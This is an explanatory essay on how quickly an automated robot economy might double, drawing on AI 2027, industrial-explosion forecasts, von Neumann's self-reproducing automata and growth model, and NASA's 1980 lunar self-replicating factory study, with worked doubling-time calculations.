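# How fast could a robot economy double? Evidence from self-replicating factories, living things and industrial data

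## What a doubling time measures, and the forecasts that use one

Forecasters of advanced AI use the term "robot economy" for an economy in which machines do all the work, including building more machines. Today a new factory needs new workers, who can't be manufactured. If AI systems could run robots well enough to replace people in mines, foundries and building sites, output could go back into making more robots, factories and power stations, and the larger stock of machines could make still more. Forecasters usually express the speed of this process as a doubling time, which is how long a quantity growing at a constant rate takes to become twice as large. Their estimates range from a few days to a couple of years, compared with roughly two decades for the world economy now.

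### The passage in *AI 2027*

A widely read version of the idea appears in *AI 2027* by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), a detailed fictional scenario of AI progress. In its "Race" ending, the United States and China open special economic zones in 2028, where a superintelligent AI plans production and governments waive the usual rules. Most of the new manufacturing capacity goes into building more, and by the end of that year the zones produce a million robots a month. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that the zones would double in about a year if they were truly autonomous, but faster because they can trade with the human economy.

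A box beside the story explains where such a number might come from. It offers no model, only a list of reference points:

| Reference point | Time given | What grows |
|---|---|---|
| The modern human economy | about 20 years to double | economic output |
| A fast-developing country such as China | sometimes under 10 years to double | economic output |
| A modern car factory | under a year to make roughly its own weight in cars | a pile of cars |
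| Plants and insects | often far under a year to double, sometimes weeks | living organisms |
| Bacteria and other tiny organisms | hours to reproduce | cells |
| An imagined ocean alga | half a day to double | cells, plus the species and floating factories that live off them |

Kokotajlo and colleagues infer from the car factory that a fully robotic economy could perhaps reproduce itself in under a year. From plants and insects, they infer that very sophisticated robots might eventually reduce this to a few weeks. They argue that an economy could double even faster, because it can divide the work among specialised factories and vehicles, while an insect has to carry all its machinery in one body. They acknowledge that these estimates are loose, and compare the exercise to asking the inventors of the steam engine how long a modern car factory would take to produce its own weight in cars.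 In their story, growth speeds up by a factor of roughly 30 (about 1.5 orders of magnitude), which would shorten a twenty-year doubling time to seven or eight months.

The entries in the table measure different things, as the right-hand column shows, so the list cannot be read as a single scale with the robot economy somewhere along it. For example, a car factory that has made its own weight in cars has not made another car factory. How much that difference matters is a question for the estimates based on factory output.

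Other forecasters have tried to calculate the doubling time. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, estimate that robot factories using today's physical technology could copy themselves about once a year, and that microscopic machines might later do so in days or weeks. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, finds from US industrial statistics that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year, or every 20 months if it reinvested only half of what it made.

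### From a growth rate to a doubling time

A quantity grows exponentially when the amount it gains at each moment is proportional to the amount already there. Start with X₀ and let the growth rate be g per year. After t years the quantity is X₀ exp(gt). It has doubled when exp(gT) = 2, and taking logarithms of both sides gives the doubling time:

T = ln 2 / g ≈ 0.693 / g

| Growth rate g (per year) | Increase over one year | Doubling time | Size after ten years, starting from 1 |
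|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 3% | 23 years | 1.35 |
| 0.59 | 80% | 14 months | 365 |
| 0.95 | 159% | 9 months | about 13,400 |

The top row is close to the growth of the present world economy. Binder derives the other two rates, one for factories working at an emergency pace and one for factories that never stop, in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026), the longer calculation behind the essay. Their doubling times differ by five months, but after ten years one economy would be about 37 times the size of the other. Any description of the world a decade after automation that uses these forecasts therefore depends heavily on the exact rate, and on that rate staying constant.

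The formula also has no upper limit. Algae that doubled twice a day for two months would double about 120 times, multiplying by roughly 10³⁶. Starting from a single cell, they would run out of room in the ocean well before the end. A doubling time describes growth only while the inputs keep up, so Kokotajlo and colleagues attach a condition about raw materials to both the car-factory and the insect comparison.

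Replication time, the time a machine takes to build one copy of itself, can differ from the doubling time. If each machine needs a year to build a copy, and the copy starts work only when it is complete, one machine becomes two after a year and four after two years, so the doubling time is also a year. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, the proceedings of a 1980 NASA summer study, use a different formula, N(T) = exp(T/t), where N is the number of machines after time T and t is the replication time. Under this formula, the population grows 2.72-fold in each replication time and doubles in 0.693 of it, a little over eight months when t is a year. The formula suits a factory that expands continuously and puts each new part to work at once, but is less apt for one that must finish a whole copy first. Starting from one machine with a replication time of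 a year, the formula gives about 22,000 machines after ten years, compared with 1,024 if each copy must be complete before it starts work.

### Four things that can double

A forecast that "the economy" or "the robots" will double every year could refer to the number of robots, the stock of physical capital, physical output or GDP. These can grow at very different rates, particularly early on.

Robots are the easiest to count. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) infers from the returns on investing in a robot that the effective "robot population" could double in a matter of months. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that yearly production was already doubling every six months. Production of robotic arms, an established industrial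 product, was about 570,000 a year and doubling every eight years. Denain and Rivière put little trust in the humanoid trend because it starts from a tiny base and most buyers want the machines for research or marketing.

Physical capital means the machines, buildings and infrastructure used in production. Robots are a small part of it. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* puts the capital of US private industry, together with the public infrastructure it depends on, at about $34 trillion. A million robots at $30,000 each would add less than a tenth of one per cent to that, so the number of robots could double many times before the capital stock grew noticeably.

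Physical output is a flow, measured in the tonnes of steel, kilowatt-hours and machine tools that an economy produces in a year. It tends to grow along with the capital that produces it over long periods, but it can grow faster than capital for a short time because many factories stand idle at night and at weekends. A plant that went from one daily shift to three could roughly triple its output without a new building, but it could do this only once. A doubling that comes from longer hours is therefore weak evidence that the economy can keep doubling.

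GDP adds up the final goods and services an economy produces, valued at their prices, and those prices would change in a robot economy. Suppose an economy makes 50 units of manufactured goods and 50 units of services, with each unit priced at $1. Automation then doubles the output of goods to 100 units and halves their price, while services stay the same. GDP has risen by 50% measured at the old prices and by 33% measured at the new ones, while total spending has not changed. Binder leaves GDP aside for this reason, and also argues that physical output is a better guide to military power and material abundance.

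Some forecasts are nevertheless about GDP. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an overview from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives a figure of 30% growth a year in the total quantity of goods and services, or a doubling about every 2.6 years. Epoch AI got this figure by putting a general-purpose robot costing under $10,000 into a standard economic growth model. Binder's headline doubling time is shorter, at one year, but it measures a different quantity, the growth of an economy that makes mostly machinery, materials and energy, and reinvests everything.

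### Fast doubling from a tiny base

An invented example shows how the growth of one sector can differ from the growth of the whole economy. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, of which a new automated sector produces 0.1. The automated sector's output doubles every year, and the rest of the economy's output stays constant.

After one year total output is 100.1. After five years the automated sector has grown 32-fold, but total output has reached only 103.1, less than ordinary growth would have produced. Total output takes almost exactly ten years to double. The next doubling takes about nineteen months, and later doubling times get closer to one year. Someone tracking only total output would see little change for most of a decade and then explosive growth, even though the automated sector grew at the same rapid rate throughout. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes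 the same mechanism, in which growth in the overall physical economy rises as automated factories become a larger fraction of it.

The same is true of actual robot figures. If humanoid production kept doubling every six months from 16,000 a year, it would pass a million a year after six doublings, or three years. Car factories make about 90 million cars a year, according to 80,000 Hours, and a humanoid needs broadly the same kinds of parts as a car, in smaller amounts. Those six doublings would therefore barely change world demand for steel, motors and electricity.

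A real economy would also redirect existing industry towards the new sector, which shortens the wait. Binder models this in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* and concludes that there is no single moment at which the economy doubles. Output of machinery and primary metals doubles within months, because the United States now makes little of either compared with what rapid growth would require. Robots go from almost none to tens of millions in a few years. Energy production, which Binder considers probably the best single proxy for the size of the economy, takes roughly four years to first double. These figures all come from the same model and assumptions, so a forecaster could accurately quote either "months" or "four years" from it.

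### Replicators, seeds and closure

A replicator is anything that makes working copies of itself, such as a cell, a machine, a factory or a whole group of industries. A seed is the first set of machines from which a self-copying factory grows. Freitas and Gilbreath present one design in which a 100-ton seed lands on the Moon and expands using local soil and sunlight. Closure is the degree to which a replicator makes or gathers everything needed to copy itself, including materials, parts and the means of assembling them.

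A doubling time means very little without some statement about closure. The NASA team imagined a robot that needs only to insert a fuse into another, otherwise finished robot to duplicate itself. It would "reproduce" in seconds, but only while someone else supplied the nearly finished robots. The special economic zones in *AI 2027* are a milder case. They double in less than a year partly because they can buy from the human economy, and Kokotajlo and colleagues expect them to need their own raw materials and energy once they are as large as that economy. Imported parts speed up early growth, but they also make the early rate a poorer guide to what the replicator could sustain alone.

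The "replicator" in these forecasts is a whole network of mines, smelters, chip plants, machine shops, power stations and construction crews. No single member, whether a robot or a factory, has to be able to copy itself. A steel mill, for example, makes steel that other plants turn into girders and machinery, some of which construction robots assemble into the next mill. The network has copied itself when it has produced a second set of everything in it.

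This explains why a robot can pay for itself in weeks while the economy around it takes a year to double. Payback time is the time a machine needs to produce value equal to its own cost. Binder supposes a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour. It earns back its price in about six weeks. If robots needed only other robots, and all their earnings bought more robots, the growth rate would be one divided by the payback time, and their number would double in about four weeks. But a factory robot is useful only with a factory, metal and power, which take much longer to reproduce. In Binder's model, making all labour free, including robots and computing, raises the maximum growth rate only from 0.56 to 0.61 a year at present operating hours.

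The same calculation applies to each industry in the network, counting the capital in that industry and everything its suppliers must provide. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* treats each industry's payback time as setting an upper limit on the growth rate of the whole, so cheap, quickly built robots cannot lift the limit set by a slow power sector. 80,000 Hours argues similarly, without the mathematics, that the speed of growth depends on how quickly anyone could build the entire production loop of solar panels, chip plants and robots, which nobody yet knows.

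## Von Neumann's theories of self-reproduction and of economic growth

Forecasts of a robot economy draw on two pieces of work by the mathematician John von Neumann. In 1932 he presented a way to calculate how fast a whole network of industries can copy itself. The calculation requires knowing what every industry consumes, and it assumes that labour is never scarce. In the late 1940s he studied whether a machine could build another machine as complicated as itself. He showed that this is logically possible, but he left out raw materials, energy and how long copying would realistically take.

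### The apparent rule against self-copying

In *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, von Neumann (1966) tried to reconcile two observations about complexity. A machine seems to be more complicated than anything it makes, as a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it cuts, yet living things produce offspring as complicated as themselves, and their descendants have become more elaborate over evolutionary time. To build another machine, a machine needs a complete description of its product, plus equipment to read the description and act on it. If makers were therefore always more complicated than their products, each generation of machines would be simpler than the last. Arthur Burks, who had worked with von Neumann on computers, put the book together after von Neumann's death from lectures of 1949 and an unfinished manuscript.

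Von Neumann imagined a machine floating in a large container among an almost unlimited supply of loose parts. It catches parts that bump into it and joins them together. He wanted only about a dozen kinds of part, and Burks reconstructed a list of eight from the notes and memories of people who heard some earlier lectures. Four handle signals. One passes on a signal from either of two inputs, one needs both inputs at once, one passes a signal only if a second signal is absent, and one produces signals. The other four are a rigid girder, a muscle that contracts when stimulated, a device that welds parts together and one that cuts them apart. To join two girders, the machine uses muscles to pull their ends together against the welding device, triggers the weld with a signal, and then relaxes the muscles. It identifies each part by testing it; for example, a girder does not conduct a signal,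 and a muscle shortens when it receives one.

How much a theory of self-reproduction must explain depends on the parts it starts with. Whole organisms can already reproduce, while with atoms the problem would get lost in the details of physics and chemistry. Von Neumann used common sense to choose parts between these extremes, and admitted that this had "thrown half of the problem out the window", possibly the more important half. The omitted half is how to make the parts from real materials.

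### A constructor, a copier, a controller and a description

The self-copying machine consists of three smaller machines and a description.

The constructor builds a machine from a description encoded in a chain of girders, where a side-piece at a joint stands for 1 and a bare joint stands for 0. It moves along the chain, consuming it, and assembles the machine from loose parts. The constructor is universal because it can build any machine made of the listed parts if given the right chain.

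The copier takes in a chain and produces two identical ones by reproducing the sequence of side-pieces and bare joints, without having to interpret it. The controller switches the other two on in the right order, then fastens the product to its description and detaches them.

None of the three can reproduce alone. A constructor with a description of a constructor builds a second constructor, but the second one has no description and so can build nothing. The copier duplicates chains, not machines. Call the three together M, and the chain that describes them φ(M). Reproduction then goes as follows:

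| Step | What happens | What exists afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | M carries a description of itself | M with φ(M) |
| 1 | The copier turns one description into two | M with two copies of φ(M) |
| 2 | The constructor builds a new M and uses up one description | the old M with one φ(M), and a new M with none |
| 3 | The controller attaches the remaining description to the new M and releases both | the old M with no description, and a new M with φ(M) |

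The new machine is a full copy of the one that started the process, but the old machine has no description left and cannot build again. The number of machines able to reproduce therefore stays at one, however many times the process runs. Burks notes that if the copier made three descriptions instead of two, each machine would end up with a description, and the number able to reproduce could double each time.

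### Why the description must be both followed and copied

If the description had to cover everything in the new machine, including the new machine's own description, it would have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on without end. The same difficulty arises in a later version of von Neumann's model, in which machines occupy squares on a grid. A machine that fills a rectangle of N squares needs a description at least 2N + 12 squares long, so the description cannot fit inside the machine it describes.

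The solution is to use the same chain in two ways. The constructor follows it as instructions to build M, and the copier duplicates it without interpreting it, which gives the new M its own description. The chain therefore has to describe only M, not itself. A copier of fixed size can duplicate a chain of any length, and for von Neumann this step overcomes the apparent rule that a maker must be more complicated than its product.

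Von Neumann also answers the objection that his argument is circular. The constructor, copier and controller are each designed to work for any machine X, and the designer chooses M itself as X only after those designs are complete.

Von Neumann's machine copies itself from a stored description rather than by inspecting its own parts, because a working machine reacts to being probed. A signal sent to identify one part could set off another that the inspector has not yet reached, changing the machine while it is being copied. The description is held in a chain of girders, which stays still while it is read. Von Neumann also suspected, but did not prove, that a machine working out its own description by self-inspection would run into logical paradoxes.

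A replicator that made only copies of itself would be of little economic use. If the chain describes both M and another machine D, each round of reproduction also produces a D, just as a self-copying factory might also make solar panels. Errors can also be inherited. A random change to the part of the chain that describes M usually leaves the offspring sterile, but if the change is in the part that describes D, the offspring reproduce normally and pass on an altered product. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, describes this capacity for heritable change as an important part of von Neumann's research. He required it to exclude trivial cases such as crystals, which also produce more of themselves as they grow.

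### From floating parts to a grid

The floating machine was hard to treat mathematically because it had to move, catch and align parts. At the suggestion of the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, von Neumann replaced the container with an endless grid of squares. Each square is in one of 29 states and changes according to its own state and those of its four neighbours. The squares don't move, and a machine is a pattern of their states. It builds by extending an arm of active squares into an empty region, setting the squares there one by one, and then sending a signal to start the new pattern. Von Neumann left the design unfinished. Burks completed it and showed that the grid can hold a machine that can both copy itself and carry out any computation.

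Two conditions for growth are visible in the grid model but not in the container model. The first concerns whether a machine stops after building one copy or keeps building, a distinction von Neumann makes. If every machine builds only one copy, the population grows by one each round (1, 2, 3, 4). It can double each round (1, 2, 4, 8) only if every machine keeps building.

The other condition is room for the copies. A parent that always built in the same place would overwrite its first copy with its second, so each machine needs rules for choosing sites that none of its relatives will use. Even with perfect rules, the doubling time could not stay constant forever. A signal crosses at most one square per time step, so after t steps all the descendants lie within t squares of the starting machine. That area grows only with the square of t, so it eventually becomes too small for an exponentially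 growing population.

### The complexity threshold

Von Neumann concluded that the apparent rule that machines can build only machines simpler than themselves holds only below some minimum complexity. Above it, machines can build others as complex as themselves or more so, and the process can become "explosive". He measured complexity crudely, by the number of parts, and guessed that the minimum was in the millions for parts as simple as those he considered.

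He called this only a guess, and he had no settled definition of complexity. The number also depends on what counts as a part. It might be millions if the parts are girders and switches, or a handful if they are finished robot arms and computers, as in the NASA example of a robot that needs only to insert a fuse. The threshold therefore doesn't set a minimum size for a self-copying factory, but it does support the weaker claim that a set of machines can be too simple to reproduce without outside help, however long it runs.

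The proof also doesn't establish how fast a machine could copy itself. Its time steps have no length in seconds, its first version ignores fuel and energy, and von Neumann claimed only that such machines could exist, not that his designs were efficient. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) records that NASA's administrator, Robert Frosch, nevertheless cited theorems of this kind in a 1979 speech proposing machines that would copy themselves from sunlight and local materials. Von Neumann's result covers assembly from ready-made parts but not turning soil into parts, which a factory would also have to do to reach full closure.

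### An economy in which goods make goods

Von Neumann's growth theory deals with real quantities of goods, which his automata theory leaves out. Von Neumann (1945), in *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium*, the English translation of work he presented in 1932, treats an economy as a list of processes. Each process uses up fixed amounts of some goods and produces fixed amounts of others over one period of time. One process might turn ore, coal and a furnace into steel and a slightly more worn furnace. Machines and buildings appear among both the inputs and the outputs, and a worn furnace counts as a different good from a new one. Peskin (2019), in *Notes on Economic Growth and Price Equilibrium*, points out that the model does not distinguish between producers and consumers; workers' food is an input like any other.

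To make the problem tractable, von Neumann assumed that doubling all the inputs of a process doubles its outputs, that labour and natural resources can expand without limit, and that everything beyond the necessities of life goes back into production.

Let aᵢⱼ be the amount of good j that process i uses, bᵢⱼ the amount it produces, and xᵢ the scale at which it runs. The economy can expand by a factor α each period if, for every good j,

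α Σ aᵢⱼxᵢ ≤ Σ bᵢⱼxᵢ

with both sums running over all the processes. In words, this period's output of every good must be enough to supply next period's larger needs. Suppose the economy produces twice as much steel as it uses up, but only 1.5 times as many machines. It can then expand by a factor of only 1.5, because machines would run short. Running the machine-building processes harder raises the ratio for machines and lowers the one for steel. The best plan raises the lowest ratio as far as it will go, and that ratio is the largest possible α.

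Von Neumann proved that this maximum exists and has a single value, as long as the economy does not split into disconnected parts. He also showed that it equals the interest factor at which no process makes a profit after paying interest. In this model, an economy that doubled every year would have an interest rate of 100% a year. Any process that could not earn that much would shut down, and any good in permanent surplus would have a price of zero. Champernowne (1971), in *A Note on J. von Neumann’s Article*, a commentary first printed beside the translation, considers mathematical elegance the paper's greatest merit, but also values the paper for treating together questions that economists had usually kept apart.

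Von Neumann's assumption of unlimited labour suits a robot economy better than today's, but his assumption of unlimited natural resources is just as doubtful for both. The maximum growth rate also applies only to the production processes included in the model, so a new invention could raise it and poorer ore could lower it.

### Flows, capital and wear

Statistics rarely record worn furnaces as separate goods. Economists therefore use a version that separates materials, which a process uses up, from capital, which it needs to have on hand. Binder's estimates for the United States take this form. In a simple case with one wear rate,

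x = Ax + δKx + gKx

Here x lists the yearly output of each industry. A gives the materials used per unit of output, K gives the stock of capital needed per unit of yearly output, and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. The terms on the right are the goods used for current production, for replacing worn-out capital and for adding new capital at the growth rate g, with nothing left for consumption.

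Rearranging gives

(I − A)⁻¹Kx = λx, where λ = 1/(g + δ)

The matrix I is the identity, which leaves any list unchanged. The expression (I − A)⁻¹K converts each industry's capital into the total output needed to make it, including the steel that goes into making more steel. Applying it to a list x usually changes the list's proportions, but for one list with every entry positive, it multiplies every entry by the same number, λ. That number is called an eigenvalue and the list an eigenvector. The eigenvector gives the balanced proportions, the mix of industries in which everything can grow together. The eigenvalue is the number of years the economy would need, at constant output and with no wear, to produce a second complete set of its capital. A shorter time means a higher von Neumann growth rate, g.

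### Steel and machines

An invented economy with two industries illustrates the calculation. Making a unit of steel uses up 0.1 units of steel, and making a machine uses up 0.4 units. Steelmaking needs a stock of 1.0 machines for each unit of yearly output, and machine-building needs 0.5. Machines wear out at 10% a year.

Suppose the economy makes 100 units of steel a year. Steelmaking uses 10, which leaves 90, enough to build 225 machines. The balanced proportions are therefore 2.25 machines for every unit of steel. Steelmaking uses 100 machines and machine-building uses 112.5, for a total stock of 212.5. Of the 225 new machines, 21.25 replace worn-out ones and 203.75 add to the stock. The growth rate is 203.75 / 212.5, or about 0.96 a year, and the doubling time is 0.693 / 0.96 years, or about 8.7 months.

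The eigenvalue is 212.5 / 225, or 0.94 years. This is how long the economy would take to make a second set of machines at constant output. It doubles sooner because each new machine immediately helps to make the rest.

Other proportions give slower growth. If the economy made 100 units of steel and 100 machines, it would need a stock of 150 machines and would add 85 to it after replacements, a growth rate of 0.57. It would use only 50 units of the steel, and the rest would pile up while machines ran short.

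Changing one assumption at a time, and rebalancing the industries where necessary, gives:

| Change | Growth rate (per year) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 8.7 months |
| Steelmaking needs 2.0 machines instead of 1.0 | 0.62 | 13 months |
| Machine-building needs 1.0 machines instead of 0.5 | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Machines wear out at 20% a year | 0.86 | 9.7 months |
| People take half the net new machines for their own use | 0.48 | 17 months |

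The economy's doubling time is about twice what the machine-building plant alone would suggest, because the plant can expand only if steelmaking expands too, and steelmaking also uses machines. In the plant, half a machine makes one machine a year, so the plant produces the equivalent of its own equipment in six months. After wear, that would imply a growth rate of 1.9 a year and a doubling time of 4.4 months.

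The calculation also assumes that goods can be used as soon as they are made. Von Neumann's original version can include a delay. Suppose production takes one year, with all inputs needed at the start and all outputs arriving at the end, and one machine in ten breaks during the year while the rest stay as good as new. Steelmaking then turns 0.1 units of steel and 1.0 machines into 1 unit of steel and 0.9 machines. Machine-building turns 0.4 units of steel and 0.5 machines into 1.45 machines. Both goods can grow together by a factor of at most about 1.67 a year, so they double in about 16 months. The materials and machines are the same as in the first calculation, but waiting a year for the output nearly doubles the doubling time.

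## NASA's 1980 lunar factory and later design studies

In 1980 a four-person team at a NASA summer study designed a self-copying factory for the Moon, taking up the practical questions that von Neumann had set aside. The team concluded that a 100-ton factory could plausibly build another 100 tons of itself each year using lunar soil and sunlight. But it had chosen the one-year copying time in advance and sized the machines to meet it.

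### A late addition to a summer study

NASA's interest grew out of a workshop at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, in June 1979. According to Freitas and Merkle, the participants imagined making a million tons of solar cells on the Moon, starting with 100 tons of machinery. The job would take 6,000 years if the machinery made only solar cells, but less than 20 if it first made more machinery.

The following summer, NASA brought 65 scientists, engineers, professors and staff to the University of Santa Clara for ten weeks to study automation in space. The study's leaders had informally decided to avoid fully self-replicating machines, which were a more controversial topic. In the third week Frosch, the NASA administrator who had proposed such machines in 1979, joined the discussions and insisted that someone study the idea. Rodger Cliff, Robert Freitas, Richard Laing and Georg von Tiesenhausen formed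 a new team, with about seven weeks left. Three of the four had already published work on replicating machines. Frosch left NASA in 1981, and its new leadership chose not to fund the team's plan.

The team asked what a factory must do to copy itself, and whether it could do all of this with lunar materials. The team allowed any technology that a dedicated programme might develop within about twenty years.

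### The 100-ton seed

In the design that Freitas and Gilbreath published, robots from the seed melt lunar soil into a floor of rock slabs and put up a roof of solar cells a few metres above it. The machinery stands between the two, in a disk 120 metres across. Mining robots dig soil from a ring-shaped pit around the disk. A chemical plant treats the soil with hydrofluoric acid and separates out metals, silicon, oxygen and the chemicals the factory uses. A fabrication section casts and cuts these materials into parts, and assembly robots join the parts into motors, gearboxes and other components. Mobile robots build the components into working machines at the edge of the disk, so the disk grows outwards.

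| Section of the seed | Estimated mass (tons) |
|---|---|
| Chemical processing | 15.3–76.4 |
| Solar roof | 22 |
| Paving robots | 12 |
| Parts fabrication | 0.1–20.4 |
| Assembly, transport and storage | 6.1–7.2 |
| Mining robots | 4.4 |
| Central computer | 2.2 |
| Radio beacons for navigation | 1.0 |
| **Total** | **63.1–145.6** |

The chemical plant could be the heaviest section, and its mass is the least certain. The team estimated it by working out how much soil the plant had to process each second and scaling down earlier designs for processing plants in space, none of which had been built. The lower total also leaves out the plant for making computer chips. The team put that plant at 3 tons in one passage and 7 tons in another, while its lowest figure for the whole fabrication section is 137 kilograms.

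The team chose 100 tons partly because it was roughly the payload of four Apollo missions to the Moon, so NASA could imagine launching it. The figure also lay between Freitas's 433-ton design for a self-copying interstellar probe and estimates of 15 to 107 tons for lunar factories that would copy only part of themselves. Frosch had also used the number in public. The only engineering reason was that some equipment cannot be scaled down proportionally below a certain size. For example, the smallest practical acid plant weighs about a ton, and the seed has two of 1.25 tons each. This suggests that a much smaller seed would need a new design, but it does not make 100 tons a minimum.

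### The one-year replication time

The team set a replication time of one year as a design requirement. It called this a "strawman", meaning a provisional figure for others to criticise. It then calculated how much machinery was needed to make 100 tons of factory in that time. The masses in the table follow from the one-year requirement.

The calculation could still have ruled out a 100-ton seed copying itself in a year, as it would have if the machinery had come to 1,000 tons. The team estimated a total of between 63 and 146 tons. If output rises in proportion to the mass of machinery, these totals correspond to replication times of about 8 and 17 months. The estimates are therefore consistent with a year, but also with times well above and below it.

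The range should probably be wider. The team's estimates of power demand run from 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts, but its 22-ton solar roof supplies only 1.7 megawatts. At the same weight per kilowatt, a roof supplying 11.5 megawatts would weigh about 150 tons, more than the rest of the seed. The team thought the lower estimates were more realistic because separating metals with acid takes much less energy than separating them with heat.

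These are also working years rather than calendar years. The basic design cannot store enough energy to run through the Moon's night, which lasts about two weeks, so the factory would be idle half the time and each working year would take two calendar years. Unpacking the seed would take one working year and building the first copy another, so the copy would be complete four calendar years after landing.

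A one-year replication time implies the following rates of work:

| Task | Work needed to build 100 tons in a working year |
|---|---|
| Digging | 4,000 tons of soil, or 3.7 tons every eight hours, shared by two robots |
| Casting | a million parts in batches of 100, one batch every 52 minutes |
| Assembly | 1.1 million operations, one every 28 seconds |
| Power | 1.7 megawatts, or about 150 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of new factory |

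The number of parts is a guess based on other machines. The average part weighs about half a kilogram in a car and one kilogram in an aircraft. The team assumed 0.1 kilograms, which it considered cautious, so 100 tons would contain a million parts. The team supposed there might be only about a thousand different kinds.

The assembly rate looked easily achievable even in 1980. A robot at the Charles Stark Draper Laboratory had put together a 17-part car alternator in 162 seconds, or 9.5 seconds a part. However, that robot built only one product, at a station designed for it. The lunar robots would have to assemble every machine in the factory, including more robots like themselves. The team acknowledged that no one had yet tried to build a robot for the final assembly of whole machines. The casting rate leaves no time for repairs, because a batch every 52 minutes fills the entire year. A second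 casting robot would help, but the factory would then have to copy that robot too.

### From replication time to doubling time

Even if a factory could copy itself in a year, its doubling time would depend on how the copies divided their work. Von Tiesenhausen and Darbro (1980), in *Self-replicating systems*, analysed several patterns of growth for a different lunar factory. Its "universal constructor", an engineering version of von Neumann's, builds a complete second factory on a neighbouring site rather than extending the first at its edges. The factory might need gigawatts of power, compared with 1.7 megawatts for the 100-ton seed.

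In one pattern, each factory builds three copies at once and then switches to making useful products. Building three at once takes three times as long as building one, so no new factory starts work for three years. In another pattern, each factory builds its three copies one after another. The first copy starts building its own copies after a year, while its parent builds the second. Freitas and Gilbreath add a "fast exponential" pattern in which all the existing factories work together on each new one. One factory builds the second in a year, two build the third in six months, three build the fourth in four months, and so on.

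| Pattern, with a replication time of one year | Factories after nine years | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Each builds three copies at once, then stops | 40 | 20 months |
| Each builds three copies in turn, then stops | 326 | 13 months |
| Each keeps building, one copy at a time | 512 | 12 months |
| All work together on each new copy | about 4,550 | 9 months |

So the same replication time gives average doubling times from 9 to 20 months, and the number of factories after nine years varies by a factor of more than 100.

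The NASA study's most striking forecast, that output could reach about a million tons a year after ten years, relies on the cooperative pattern. It counts only working years, so the ten years would take twenty calendar years. It also leaves out the year for unpacking the seed, which is included in the figures for ordinary doubling. Including that year reduces the forecast to about 455,000 tons a year, compared with 51,200 tons for ordinary doubling.

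Cooperative growth also assumes that any number of factories can work together on building the next one without interfering with one another. With 1,000 factories, they would have to finish it in under nine hours. A single factory that expands continuously could get some of the same benefit more easily.

### Kinds of closure

All these patterns depend on the factory never running short of anything it cannot make. The NASA team distinguished between matter, energy and information closure.

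Closure of matter has two main parts. Materials closure means the factory can extract every chemical element and make every alloy and chemical it needs. Parts closure means it can turn those materials into every component, down to the screws. A factory could have either without the other. For example, it might make steel but no ball bearings, or have machines for every part but no source of chlorine for its chemical plant.

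Energy closure requires the factory to generate enough power, in the right form, to run itself and build its copy. In the lunar design, it must therefore make its own solar cells. Information closure requires the factory to control all the work without outside help. The team estimated that a full description of the seed would take about 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, and that running it would take far less information. Storing that much would be easy now, but the factory would also need software that could use the information to diagnose faults and make repairs.

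Each kind of closure can fail in three ways. The factory might be unable to make some item at all, which is a failure of qualitative closure. It might make the item but not enough of it, which is a failure of quantitative closure. Or it might make enough, but too slowly to finish the copy in the time allowed, which the team called a failure of throughput closure. Only throughput closure depends on the replication time, so almost any factory that achieves the other two can achieve it if the designers accept slower growth.

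Designers find gaps in closure by comparing what the factory needs with what it can make, then add machines to supply what is missing. Those machines may contain parts that the factory also can't make. Suppose a factory has 1,000 kinds of part, the machines that make them add 500 new kinds, the machines that make those add 250, and so on, halving each time. The list stops growing at about 2,000. If every kind of part required at least one new kind, the list would never end. The team accepted that the process does end for a large enough set of machines, because the world's industry already makes all its own machines, but could not say how small such a set could be.

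The 90–96% closure mentioned in the NASA study comes from earlier studies of space factories that were not meant to copy themselves. The remaining 4–10% would be imported "vitamin parts" such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. According to Freitas and Merkle, the NASA team itself aimed for 100% closure in materials, parts and energy, which included making chips on the Moon. It did not necessarily aim for full closure in information, so people or computers on Earth could still have directed the work. The team also thought that importing some parts might be more practical at first.

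### Getting every element from lunar soil

How close a factory can get to materials closure depends on how much soil it is willing to process. For each element, the team calculated an extraction ratio, the mass of soil needed to supply enough of that element for one unit mass of factory:

R = O / (E × I)

Here O is the element's share of the finished factory, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction that the chemical plant recovers, which the team assumed to be 0.93.

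Suppose a factory is 10% aluminium and 0.1% chlorine by mass. Soil from the Moon's dark plains is 6.8% aluminium but only about 26 parts per million chlorine. Each ton of factory then needs 1.6 tons of soil for its aluminium and 42 tons for its chlorine. The same soil can supply both, so the scarcer element, chlorine, determines how much soil the factory must process.

The team compared three lists of elements:

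| Basis for the list | Elements | Soil needed per ton of factory for full closure |
|---|---|---|
| All the main elements used in US industry | 84 | 2,984 tons |
| A simpler average of US resource use | 28 | 1,631 tons |
| The team's list for the lunar factory | 18 | 45 tons |

In all three cases, 2 to 14 tons of soil would be enough for 90% closure. Supplying the last tenth of the factory's mass therefore requires many times more digging and chemical processing. The team estimated that a factory able to extract every element in common industrial use would take 100 to 1,000 years to copy itself. Only a much shorter list of elements would allow full closure with a replication time of about a year.

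The team began its short list with the elements needed for structures, electronics and magnets. It added the chemicals needed to extract those elements, then whatever was needed to make the chemicals, and continued until nothing new appeared. The final list had 18 elements, 12 minerals or types of mineral and 11 other chemicals. It had no copper, nickel, zinc or tungsten, so the factory would use aluminium wire and iron magnets. Machines built from such a limited set of materials might be heavier or wear out sooner, and either would lengthen the replication time.

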